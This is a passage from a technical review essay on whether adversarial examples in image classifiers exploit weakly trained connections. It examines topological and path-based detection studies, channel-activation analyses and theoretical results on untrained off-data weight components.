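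Goibert and colleagues tested whether weak connections are more useful for detecting attacks than other connections. When they ran the detector on the CIFAR-10 ResNet with well-optimised connections instead, the AUC was lower. In the poster, they compared weak connections with equal numbers of random ones on all four datasets, repeating the random selection and plotting the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results. The weak connections gave better results.

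The random control is the more convincing of the two because it keeps the number of edges equal and covers four datasets. But the poster and the paper define weak edges differently, so the two controls may test different groups of connections. If the fraction of edges was tuned for weak edges and then applied to random ones, the comparison is biased towards the weak edges.

Even if weak edges are better for detection, they may not be the ones that change the network's answer. Suppose an edge normally carries a signal of 0.02, which varies by about 0.01 between clean images, and an attack adds 0.03. The change is three times the normal variation, so a detector can easily spot it. Another edge, from a different neuron, normally carries 2 and varies by 0.5, and the attack adds 0.3. This change is within the normal variation, but it changes the next neuron's input ten times as much and so does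 more to cause the error.

The choice of layers raises a similar problem. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the detector uses only layers near the output. By that point, earlier layers have changed the activations, which may already favor the wrong answer. Unusual signals in the weak edges of these late layers could therefore be a result of the error.

Goibert and colleagues argue that persistence diagrams respond to attacks but not to random noise. They illustrate this with a set of points arranged in a circle, where random noise hardly changes the diagram but a single badly placed point adds an abnormal feature. The example shows a general property of persistence diagrams, but it does not test how noise affects a neural network's induced graph.

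They also trained a small network to sort 3-by-3 images into two classes. The diagram of an adversarial image had a point unlike any in the diagrams of clean images from either class. But the pixels within each class varied with a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the attack could change each pixel by 0.1, or two standard deviations. An image with every pixel shifted that much is far from anything in the training data, so its diagram might look strange even if the network classified it correctly.

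### Earlier detection with the strongest connections

*Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* selected edges in nearly the opposite way. For each image, its detector kept the 1% of edges in each layer that carried the most signal. It then computed their persistent homology, discarded components with short lifetimes, and counted the remaining edges. The detector flagged the image as adversarial if the count was unusually high.

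The test used a small convolutional network for MNIST, with 450 clean images and 450 adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The detector missed 10 of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 18 clean ones, an accuracy of 96.9%. It did better against a version of the attack that makes the network more confident in the wrong answer, missing none and wrongly flagging 14 clean images, an accuracy of 98.4%. The perturbations in this version were about twice as large, with an average $L_2$ size of 3.54 instead of 1.83.

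The edges that carry the most signal are not necessarily well trained, but attacks on MNIST can be clearly detected from them. Good detection is therefore not limited to weakly trained connections.

The detector's accuracy depended heavily on the minimum lifetime. With a minimum of 0.1, it missed 10 of the ordinary adversarial images, but with a minimum of 0.05 it missed 158. The best result is probably somewhat optimistic, because these settings were compared on the same images used to test the detector.

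### Measurements on the whole graph

*Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks* (Gebhart and Schrater, 2019) applies persistent homology to the whole induced graph. It proposes that networks have "holes", patterns of activation that a neuron maps to zero. Information lost in a hole may not reach later layers, so an attacker could exploit one by moving the features that identify a class into it. If so, adversarial inputs should break the network's activity into more fragments.

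They computed the components of the graph for 2,000 images and their adversarial versions, and joined the components into one subgraph per image. They then counted the neurons in each subgraph and calculated the average eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix that describes how strongly the neurons are connected. For comparison, they added random noise to images until the network misclassified them. The table gives the averages for two of their MNIST networks. L-BFGS is the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues used to find the first adversarial examples.

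| Input | Linear network: neurons | Linear network: eigenvalue | ReLU network: neurons | ReLU network: eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 457 | 0.18 | 1,825 | 0.82 |
| L-BFGS | 708 | 0.12 | 3,285 | 0.48 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1,100 | 0.07 | 3,724 | 0.39 |
| PGD | 813 | 0.10 | 3,433 | 0.46 |
| Random noise | 765 | 0.14 | 3,387 | 0.85 |

The larger subgraphs and smaller eigenvalues, which Gebhart and Schrater read as confirmation that attacks fragment the network's activity, have a simpler explanation. The linear network has 1,100 neurons, 784 of them input pixels, so the Carlini-Wagner subgraphs contain every neuron. The clean subgraphs lack 643 neurons on average. Because only 316 neurons are not pixels, at least 327 of those missing must be pixels.

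Most pixels in a clean MNIST image are black, with a value of exactly zero, so all their edges have weight zero and they do not enter the graph. Any perturbation that makes such a pixel slightly grey adds it to the graph. In a linear network, the other neurons are almost never exactly zero, so the neurons missing from the graph are probably nearly all background pixels. That would leave about 141 inked pixels, a realistic number for a handwritten digit.

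This would also explain why the average eigenvalue fell. The average eigenvalue of a Laplacian is twice the total edge weight divided by the number of neurons. In the linear network, multiplying the average eigenvalue by the number of neurons gives about 82 for clean images, 85 for L-BFGS, 77 for Carlini-Wagner and 81 for PGD, so the total edge weight hardly changed. The average fell because the graph gained neurons, most of them probably background pixels with very weak edges. The ReLU network shows the same pattern for the three attacks.

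Random noise also enlarged the subgraphs, so their size does not distinguish an attack from noise. The total signal rose under noise, perhaps because fooling the network with noise took much larger changes.

The same effect could have helped Goibert and colleagues' detector on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the images have large black areas and the detector used all layers. The effect would not arise if they rescaled the pixels so that black was no longer zero. It cannot explain the results on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the images are colour photographs and the detector used only late layers.

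Gebhart and Schrater also found that adversarial images' subgraphs still contained information about the correct class. They trained an SVM to classify clean images from the edges in their subgraphs, then tested it on adversarial ones. On the ReLU network in the table, it recovered the correct class for 87.7% of PGD examples and 77.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples, all of which the network had misclassified. The attacks evidently left much of the original pattern of activity intact.

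### A different explanation from the same graphs

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) revised the work in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, dropping the explanation based on holes. They added a larger network for CIFAR-10 and compared each adversarial image with a copy containing random noise of the same $L_2$ size. They conclude that the direction of a perturbation, not just its size, affects the subgraph. The experiments on weakly trained connections lack this kind of noise control.

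Most adversarial images produced subgraphs with more edges than their clean originals, including 80% of those for the CIFAR-10 network. Gebhart and colleagues then checked whether the extra edges were typical of the class the network wrongly predicted, and found that they were not typical of that class or any other.

This partly agrees with Goibert and colleagues, who also expect attacks to add signal unrelated to the wrong class. But Gebhart and colleagues argue that a perturbation travels along the dominant structure that the original image activates and causes changes in later layers. On this view, the attack works through connections that the clean image already uses strongly, and the additional weak activity may be a side effect. Neither team disabled the relevant connections in these detection experiments, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

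Gebhart's methods also select different edges for each image. The fixed set that Goibert and colleagues use is better for testing a claim about particular connections, and it requires less computation. Gebhart and Schrater acknowledge that computing the whole graph does not scale in memory or time.

### Later detectors

No independent replication of Goibert and colleagues' results appears to have been published, although they released their code. Later topological studies of image classifiers have mostly addressed other questions or used other parts of the network. For example, the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes a study of how adversarial training changes the way images cluster in a deep layer. In that study, clusters with mixed labels tended to lie at the boundaries between classes.

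*Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior* (2024) trained separate detectors for FGSM, PGD and BIM, an iterated version of FGSM, and a fourth for all three together. The datasets had between 8,087 and 9,489 adversarial images per attack and the same number of clean originals. Each detector was trained on 80% of its dataset and tested on the other 20%. These detectors are supervised, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of a detector trained only on clean images.

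*Neural Network Adversarial Perturbation Analysis and Detection*, an undergraduate thesis (Liu, 2026), reports an AUC of 0.95 on several datasets. The method treats the last hidden layer's activations for 25 images as a cloud of points and computes its persistent homology, including its loops. An SVM then learns to separate groups of clean images from groups of adversarial ones. The method measures how the activations of different images relate to one another, not how signal flows through connections. It also scores whole groups, so in this form it can't check a single image.

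## Whether adversarial inputs take different routes through the network

Goibert and colleagues chose connections by how training had changed them, then looked for signs of an attack in those connections. Other researchers have traced an image's route, which is the set of neurons, channels or connections that contributed most to the network's answer for that image. They don't consider how training changed the connections, so their method offers an independent test of the claim that adversarial inputs take different routes.

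If attacks work through connections that clean inputs do not use, an adversarial image should reach the wrong class by a route that clean images of that class never take. But an attack could also use a well-trained route. An altered photograph of a deer might activate the same connections as real photographs of aeroplanes, in which case weakly trained connections would have little to do with the error.

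### Tracing a route back from the answer

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, traced the routes images take through a network's channels. A channel is the output of one filter in a convolutional layer, and it shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Their method multiplies each channel by a number called a control gate. For each image, it learns gate values that preserve the network's prediction, and the values from all layers describe the route. They then trained a classifier to separate the routes of adversarial images from those of real ones, and reported a high detection rate.

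In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) point out two drawbacks of the learned gates. Learning them took about 106 seconds per image on AlexNet, an older ImageNet network. The gates also take any value between 0 and 10, so researchers cannot simply merge the routes of many images into one route for a class. Their alternative, the effective path, works with individual connections, requires no learning and took 1.4 seconds per image on the same network.

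The extraction begins in the last layer, at the neuron for the predicted class. That neuron's input is a sum of contributions, each of them an activation multiplied by a weight. The method ranks the contributions from largest to smallest and keeps the fewest that together supply a share $\theta$ of the total:

$$\min_{K}|K|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{k\in K}n_k\,w_{k,p}\;\ge\;\theta\,n_p .$$

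Here $n_p$ is the total input to neuron $p$, $n_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ in the previous layer, and $w_{k,p}$ is the weight between the two neurons. The method then repeats this step one layer back for every neuron at the other end of a kept connection, and continues until it reaches the first layer. The effective path is everything it has kept.

Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and −2.5, which add up to 4. With $\theta=0.5$, the value Qiu and colleagues normally use, the kept connections must supply at least 2, so the first one is enough. Even with $\theta=1$, the first two are enough. The path therefore leaves out the −2.5 connection, although only the first connection affected the neuron more. The induced graph uses absolute values, so it would include this connection.

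The path also leaves out small contributions when a few large ones suffice, so it could miss part of a diffuse signal. But if thousands of weak connections supplied most of a neuron's input, the method would have to keep many of them, and adversarial paths would be larger than clean ones. Qiu and colleagues compared the overlap between paths instead of their size.

They built each class's path by combining the paths of all training images that the network correctly assigned to that class. They also combined the paths of the whole training set into an overall path, which contained 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5, 17.2% in VGG-16, 20.5% in AlexNet, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4. Accuracy dropped immediately when they disabled parts of this overall path.

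These figures fit the idea that a minority of highway edges carries the information from clean inputs. But they do not show that clean inputs do not use the other connections. At $\theta=0.5$, the kept connections need to supply only half of each neuron's input, so a connection outside the path may still contribute to every answer.

Different classes use partly different connections. In LeNet, two digits share about half of all the connections that either one uses. The share is about 0.6 for 5 and 8, which look alike, and averages 0.35 between 1, which has the most distinctive shape, and the other digits.

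### Overlap with the predicted class and the runner-up

Qiu and colleagues then measured how much of an image's path lies within the path of the class that the network predicts. If $S$ is the set of connections in the image's path and $\tilde S_p$ is the set for the predicted class, the overlap is

$$J=\frac{|S\cap\tilde S_p|}{|S|}.$$

On LeNet, nearly all clean test images had an overlap of 1, even though Qiu and colleagues had not used them to build the class paths. Most adversarial images scored lower. On AlexNet and ResNet-50, adversarial images also had lower average overlap than clean ones. On AlexNet, overlap varied from layer to layer in almost the same way for all six attacks.

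Qiu and colleagues found the opposite when they traced the path from the class with the second-highest score. Adversarial images overlapped more with that class's usual path than clean images did, because an adversarial image's second-ranked class is often its original class. The picture of a deer still activates much of the deer path, but the deer class scores slightly lower than the predicted class. This agrees with Gebhart and Schrater, who could usually recover the correct class from an adversarial image's subgraph.

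Qiu and colleagues conclude that attacks "modify the normally inactive path to fool the DNN". The low overlap with the predicted class supports part of this conclusion, that the adversarial image raises the wrong class's score through connections that the class's own training images do not rely on. However, deer images could regularly use a connection that is unusual for aeroplanes. Showing that the connections are normally inactive would require checking how many of them lie outside every class's path, and the overlap score compares an image with only one class.

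Low overlap can also occur without an attack. A detector based on these scores flagged 93.85% of randomly generated images on LeNet and had an AUC of 0.91 for such images on AlexNet. Clean images that the network misclassifies might also score low, because Qiu and colleagues built the class paths only from correctly classified images.

The detector adds up the overlaps with the predicted class across the layers and subtracts those with the runner-up, using a learned weight for each layer. A low result suggests an attack. The table shows the AUCs that Qiu and colleagues report for this simple version.

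| Network and dataset | Attacks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Five untargeted attacks | 0.92–0.95 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Most untargeted attacks | 0.85–0.86 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Most untargeted attacks | 0.88–0.89 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Targeted Carlini-Wagner | 0.94 |

BIM was the hardest untargeted attack to detect on ImageNet, with an AUC of 0.82. Qiu and colleagues attribute the better result for the targeted attack to its larger perturbations. They used only one test image per ImageNet class to limit the amount of computation.

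They also say that the detector needs no knowledge of a specific attack, but they learned the layer weights from a tenth of the adversarial examples, which came from all the attacks. In a separate experiment, they trained the detector on some attacks and added the others one by one. It already recognised the attacks it had not yet seen, which supports the weaker claim that it doesn't need examples of every attack. The detector based on control gates did much worse on unseen attacks.

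Two other papers also separate adversarial from clean images by their routes through the network. *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks* (2019) extracts a subnetwork for each class and reports that its features separate the two kinds of image better than the full network's features do. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that traces "critical attacking paths" through neurons with high gradients. A high gradient means the output is sensitive to that neuron, and a connection with a large, well-trained weight can easily produce a high gradient.

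### Channels that adversarial images switch on

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) report evidence for a more diffuse signal. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and averaged each of the 512 channels in the second-to-last layer over all positions in the image. They then compared clean test images with PGD examples made from them.

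The adversarial images generally produced larger activations. This effect may be partly specific to PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the network's answer has changed and so tends to produce very confident errors.

Bai and colleagues also counted how often images of a single class activated each channel, counting a channel as active if its value exceeded 1% of the largest activation in the layer. Clean images activated some channels often and others rarely. Adversarial images activated the channels more evenly, switching on many of the rarely active ones and inhibiting some of the frequently active ones. Bai and colleagues describe the rarely active channels as redundant and less important for the prediction. These channels seem similar to the surplus connections that Goibert and colleagues describe.

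A channel that is rare for one class may be common for another. Suppose each class has its own 50 channels, and an attack sends aeroplane images to the nine other classes equally often. Each adversarial image activates only the 50 well-established channels of the wrong class. Across the whole set, each of those channels is active in about 11% of images, so the counts look even although no single image produced a diffuse signal. Counting the active channels in each adversarial image separately would show whether the signal is diffuse within individual images or only across the set.

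In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted channels by their effect on the correct class's score. In a ResNet-18, the last layer computes the class scores directly from the second-to-last layer's channels, so its weights show whether each channel raises or lowers a given score. In a normally trained network, clean images strongly activated the channels that raise the correct class's score, while adversarial images tended to amplify the channels that lower it.

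These channels are relevant to the prediction, and many of them probably have large weights. If the channels are ordered from the most positive weight to the most negative, the weights closest to zero lie where the sign changes, and the last channels have large negative weights. This fits the idea that adversarial inputs take over an existing route better than the idea that they spread over weak connections. But the result also follows almost directly from the misclassification. The activations in this layer cannot be negative, so the score of the correct class can fall only if its supporting channels weaken or its opposing channels strengthen.

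Both teams repeated the comparison after adversarial training. Bai and colleagues found that the training shrank the gap in activation magnitude, mainly by lowering activations on adversarial images, and brought the activation frequencies of most channels close to those for clean images. Yan and colleagues found that it strengthened the supporting channels on adversarial images and weakened the opposing ones. Some of the difference remained in both studies. In Bai and colleagues' study, adversarial images still activated redundant channels, roughly numbers 350 to 500 in their ordering. In Yan and colleagues' ordering, about 150 opposing channels between numbers 350 and 512 were still much more active on adversarial images than on clean ones.

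Yan and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 46.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy ranged from 69.0% for automobiles to 16.7% for cats. The most active channels for automobiles were usually those that supported the class most, while those for cats supported it less strongly.

Both teams then tried to suppress the unwanted channels during adversarial training. Bai and colleagues scale each channel by its learned importance for the class, and report that this consistently improves robustness. Yan and colleagues object that this method may not suppress the channels it targets. Their own method scales channels by their estimated effect on the highest class scores, and raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack by 4 percentage points. This is evidence that the channels contribute to the errors rather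 than merely accompany them. But it applies to whole channels, and the many weights into and out of each channel have different training histories.

### Taking over another class's route

To change an answer, an attack can lower the score of the correct class, raise the score of another class, or do both. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the two effects on ImageNet. They divided each adversarial image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. Let $d_{0}$ be the amount by which the correct class's score then rises, and $d_{t}$ the amount by which the wrong class's score falls. Their promotion-suppression ratio is

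$$r=\log_2\frac{d_{t}}{d_{0}}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, the perturbation in that square promotes the wrong class at least twice as much as it suppresses the correct one. If $r$ is below −1, the reverse is true. Xu and colleagues call anything in between balanced.

Carlini and Wagner's attack makes a network classify a badger as a computer in one example, and most of the perturbation promotes the computer class. In another, the network classifies a Japanese spaniel as a bullfrog. The perturbation suppresses the correct class mainly at the dog's face and promotes the wrong class in the area that the network treats as the bullfrog's face. Such perturbations seem to produce evidence for a particular class in a particular place, which suggests that they take over an existing route through the network. But these measurements show only how pixels affect class scores, so a perturbation that promotes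 "computer" could act through strong connections or through thousands of weak ones.

Xu and colleagues also report a close link between how sensitive a hidden unit is to attacks and how well it can be interpreted as a concept, such as a texture or an object part.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, traced how adversarial inputs take over the prediction across the layers of a ResNet-101. For each image, they looked for the smallest set of feature maps, the outputs of individual filters, that preserves the network's prediction. They call this set and its connections a datapath. They selected feature maps by their contribution to the prediction because the most active neurons can be irrelevant to it. In an example from the 2018 version of the paper, the neuron most activated by a photograph of a sheepdog had learned to detect a ball.

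In the main example, an attack makes the network classify a panda as a guenon, a kind of monkey. The datapath of the adversarial image starts close to that of the original, moves away from it, and finally merges with that of a real guenon photograph. A researcher who specialised in attacks used the tool to find out why. An early feature map no longer detected a boundary between black and white, and a later one then failed to detect the panda's ear. A map that detects animal eyes responded to the perturbation near the top right corner of the picture, and maps that detect monkey faces then responded to the same region. In a second example, the network failed to detect a cannon's wheel, while streaks on the ground activated a detector for the net of a racket.

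These detectors respond to recognisable features and are useful on clean images, so they are not poorly trained. A small change in the early layers appears to have grown from layer to layer until it activated part of the route that the network normally uses for another class.

The examples are detailed but hand-picked, and the method encourages datapaths to merge. Several feature maps can do nearly the same job, so an image can have several equally good datapaths. Cao and colleagues found two for one deer photograph, each using a different map that detected deer heads. To make datapaths easier to compare, they set the program to prefer feature maps that the images share, which may exaggerate the merging.

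Even with this preference, Cao and colleagues rarely found the pattern when they tested for it systematically. They required the adversarial datapath to move steadily away from the original and towards the wrong class through each of the last eight layers. In a test with 100 classes, they compared each misclassified image with the wrong-class photograph whose datapath was most similar. They found the full pattern in about 4% of cases, compared with about 1% when they used an earlier extraction method without the preference. The criterion is strict, since a single step in the other direction rules out an image, but the test does not show that attacks usually work through the takeover.

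In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) traced each pixel's pathways through the filters of a VGG-16 network. For each image, they recorded the share of pixels whose strongest pathways led to each of 5,696 feature maps in 18 layers. When they used FGSM to make the network classify a deer as an aeroplane, the adversarial image's route gradually moved away from the original deer's and towards that of a real aeroplane.

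They then measured the distances between routes for 400 groups of CIFAR images, each with an original, its adversarial version and a clean image of the class the network wrongly predicted. The adversarial images' routes were farther from those of the clean wrong-class images than the originals' routes were, so by this measure the attack usually moved the route away from the predicted class. The distance covers all 18 layers, so large differences in the early layers could hide the routes converging near the output.

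The method also limits what either result can show. Lyu and colleagues add 1 to every filter weight when they calculate how strongly a pixel reaches a feature map. Trained filter weights are usually much smaller than 1, so the added 1 probably affects the calculation more than the weights do. The pathways may therefore mainly reflect which neurons remain active after ReLU and pooling.

### Spreading and merging at different depths

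An attack could spread over unusual connections in the early layers and take over a strong route in the later ones. A small perturbation might cause many slight disturbances early on, which later layers would combine into a few strong signals that activate the usual detectors of the wrong class. Cao and colleagues' panda example fits this pattern, with a slightly disturbed edge detector at the beginning and a monkey detector at the end.

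The effective paths in AlexNet give some support to this account. Compared with clean images, adversarial images lost the most overlap with the predicted class around the boundary between the convolutional and fully connected layers. The loss was smaller nearer the output, as expected if the adversarial route joined the usual one there. In ResNet-50, however, the loss was largest in the last several layers, so the routes were most unusual in different parts of the two networks.

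How the paths are constructed also affects this comparison. Paths are extracted backward from the predicted class, so every adversarial path ends at the same neuron as the paths of that class's clean images. Qiu and colleagues found that class paths contain a much larger share of the connections in the first layers, so almost any image will overlap with them and look normal there. A gap could therefore appear in the middle layers even if the attack disturbed all the layers equally.

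The evidence that adversarial inputs take over an existing route is clearer for individual examples, while the evidence that they take an unusual route is clearer for large sets of images. Both can be true, because a wrong class can win through some of its usual detectors even when the activity reaching them comes through connections that clean images of that class seldom use. Evidence from the second-to-last layer also suggests that the final step often relies on channels with strong effects on the class scores. If weakly trained connections matter, they are more likely to matter in earlier layers, where the attack has yet to produce a clear signal for another class.

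### How to measure the training of a route

None of these studies measured how well trained the connections on an adversarial route were. Qiu and colleagues came closest by extracting the class paths of a ResNet at different stages of training. They found that path density stayed level at first and then fell rapidly, which means that training concentrates the routes of clean images on fewer connections. But they did not trace adversarial images in this experiment or record how far the weights on the paths had moved.

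A direct measurement would require a network whose starting weights the researchers have saved. It would begin with the margin, which is the score of the wrong class minus the score of the correct one. An attack succeeds by making the margin positive, and the question is which connections carry the change. For a clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$, the contribution of the connection from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$ is

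$$c_{uv}=\bar g_v\,w_{vu}\,\big(a_u(x')-a_u(x)\big).$$

The last factor is the change in the activation of neuron $u$, and $w_{vu}$ is the weight. The factor $\bar g_v$ measures how strongly the margin responds to the input to neuron $v$, averaged along a straight line from that layer's clean inputs to its adversarial ones. In a network without skip connections, the contributions within any one layer add up to the total change in the margin. Unlike the effective path, this calculation includes small contributions and negative ones.

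The researchers would then rank the weights in each layer by movement, the distance between their starting and final values, and add up the contributions of the group that moved least. For a convolutional layer, they would first combine each weight's contributions from all the places where the network uses it. They should repeat the calculation, ranking the weights by magnitude increase instead of movement.

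The share of the change in the margin carried by weakly trained connections means little without comparisons. Small weights carry less of any signal, so a fair control group would contain the same number of connections from the same layer, with similar final weights but more movement during training. A second comparison would replace the attack with random noise of the same size, and a third would replace the adversarial image with a clean image of the wrong class. The hypothesis predicts that weakly trained connections carry a larger share of the change than the control group does, and a larger share under attack than with random noise or the clean image. If the 30% of weights that moved least carried 3% of the change, they would explain very little of the error.

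## Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a claim related to the hypothesis in a simplified setting. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* studies networks whose training data vary along only some directions of the input space. In these networks, gradient descent leaves part of every first-layer weight vector exactly at its random starting value, and an attacker can use that part to change the network's answer.

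### Flat data and leftover weights

Their network has $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons and a single output, whose sign is the predicted class:

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x).$$

Each first-layer weight starts as a random number with variance $1/d$. Each output weight $u_i$ is fixed at either $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$, so training changes only the first layer. All the data lie in a subspace $P$ with $d-\ell$ dimensions. The $\ell$ dimensions at right angles to $P$ are the off-data directions.

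The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weight vector is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number:

$$\nabla_{w_i}L=\sum_j c_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The number $c_{ij}$ depends on the label, the network's output and whether neuron $i$ is active. Since every $x_j$ lies in $P$, every update does too. The part of $w_i$ at right angles to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, therefore keeps its random starting value however long training continues. It has no effect on clean inputs, because $\hat w_i^\top x=0$ for every $x$ in $P$, so the loss doesn't push it towards zero.

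It does affect inputs that leave $P$. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is the sum of $u_iw_i$ over the $k$ active neurons, and its off-data part is a sum of $k$ random vectors, $u_i\hat w_i$. Each has a squared length of about $\ell/(md)$, so the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$. After an allowance for chance, Melamed and colleagues obtain

$$\left\|\Pi_{P^\perp}\frac{\partial N(x_0)}{\partial x}\right\|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

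with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are off-data, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/2}$, or about 0.35. For images of 784 pixels, the chance that it fails is then less than one in ten billion.

Whether 0.35 is a large gradient depends on the length of the inputs. An input with 784 values of size 1 has a length of 28. If the network's output for it is 1 and the gradient stays constant, an off-data step of 1/0.35, or just under 3, brings the output to zero. That step is about a tenth of the input's length, and it takes the input no closer to any example of the other class.

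### From a large gradient to a wrong answer

The gradient may not stay constant, because ReLU neurons switch on and off along the way. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) later proved that two-layer networks trained on flat data are almost linear in the off-data directions over the distances that matter for an attack. Melamed and colleagues took another route and built a perturbation directly from the leftover weights. For an input that the network labels positive, it is

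$$z=\alpha\Big(\sum_{u_i<0}\hat w_i-\sum_{u_i>0}\hat w_i\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets its length. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so each neuron responds mainly to its own term in the sum. The perturbation therefore raises the input to every neuron with a negative output weight and does not raise it for any neuron with a positive one. With enough active negative neurons, the output changes sign. Apart from its sign, the direction of $z$ is the same for every input in $P$, and only the necessary length varies.

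The theorem limits that length to

$$\|z\|\le 8\sqrt2\,N(x_0)\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current answer. If those are a quarter of all neurons and half the dimensions are off-data, the limit is 64 times the network's output. For an output of 1 and input values of size 1, this is shorter than the input itself only when there are more than 4,096 input values.

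The proof also requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$. With 784 pixels, a network can have at most three hidden neurons under this condition, even if almost every direction is off-data. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and the bound on the gradient holds without it. The theorem explains how leftover weights can produce adversarial examples, but it does not cover image classifiers of ordinary size.

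### Shrinking the leftover weights

If leftover weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues start with smaller weights by lowering the initial variance from $1/d$ to $1/(2d^2)$, which keeps the off-data gradient to at most $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.036 for 784 pixels. $L_2$ regularisation, which adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss and works like weight decay, shrinks the weights during training. Each step multiplies the leftover part by $1-\eta\lambda$, and fitting the data does not offset this shrinkage. In one of their experiments $\eta$ was 0.02 and $\lambda$ was 0.005, so 10,000 steps would reduce the leftover weights to 37% of their initial size.

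Their experiments go beyond the theory by training all the layers. They placed seven points on the line $y=x$ in a plane and trained a two-layer and a five-layer network to classify them. With ordinary starting weights, the class boundary passed close to the points on both sides of the line. When they divided the starting weights by three or added the penalty, the five-layer network's boundary crossed the line almost at right angles, so a point had to move much farther off the line to change class.

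They also trained a three-layer network on MNIST after reducing the images to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors and attacked 200 images with PGD. With smaller starting weights, attacks needed larger perturbations, both when restricted to directions off the data subspace and when unrestricted. Attacks confined to the data subspace hardly changed. This difference is good evidence that the leftover weights caused much of the vulnerability in that network. However, reducing the images to 32 dimensions guaranteed that there would be leftover weights.

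Ordinary MNIST images lie only roughly in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 principal components account for 90% of their variance and 153 for 95%. The remaining variance is small but not zero, so training slightly changes most of the weights in the remaining directions. Curved data are another obstacle, which they leave as an open problem.

### Directions and connections

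Suppose a neuron has two inputs and the training data vary only along (1, 1), as in the seven-point experiment. Training moves its weights from (0.3, −0.3) to (1.3, 0.7). Both weights increase by 1, but the component (0.3, −0.3) is left over from before training. The leftover part of a weight vector is therefore not a set of weakly trained connections.

| | First weight | Second weight | Component along (1, 1) | Component along (1, −1) |
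|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| After training | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.41 | 0.42 |

Both connections moved by 1.0 and both grew, so none of the selection criteria that Goibert and colleagues used would classify either one as weakly trained. But training did not change the weights' component along (1, −1). An attacker who pushes the input in that direction exploits this unchanged component through two well-trained connections.

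Pruning could even increase the off-data component. Removing the second connection because it is smaller changes the weights to (1.3, 0) and raises the off-data component from 0.42 to 0.92. To eliminate this component, an engineer would have to change both original weights to 1, which would leave the neuron's response to every clean input the same.

A direction in which the training data never varies corresponds to specific connections when that direction is a single input. If a pixel is black in every training image and the program stores black as zero, the weights from that pixel to a fully connected layer receive no gradient from the data, so these connections are literally untrained. Some background pixels in EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST that includes letters, are constant in this way. But a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in the image, so a few constant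 pixels do not leave any of its weights untrained.

### Networks that are random or nearly random

A network can have adversarial examples before any training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step usually changes the sign of a random two-layer network's output. The step is about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input vector's length, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, or 3.6% for 784 pixels. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends it to other activation functions.

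A single random neuron without ReLU shows why. If it has $d$ weights with variance 1 and an input of length 1, the weighted inputs mostly cancel, and the output is about 1 in size. The gradient is the weight vector, whose length is about $\sqrt d$. Because an attacker can choose the sign of every change so that nothing cancels, a step of length $1/\sqrt d$ changes the output by about 1. The argument that many small weights could matter together relies on the same contrast between cancelling and adding up.

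Random networks cannot classify anything, so Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied networks that can in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. In lazy training, a very wide network fits its data although no neuron's weight vector moves further than $C_0/\sqrt m$ from its starting point, where $C_0$ is a constant. Wang and colleagues proved that for an input of length 1, a single gradient step of length on the order of $1/\sqrt d$ changes the network's answer with high probability. This holds for every network whose weight vectors stay within that distance of their starting points, whatever the training method.

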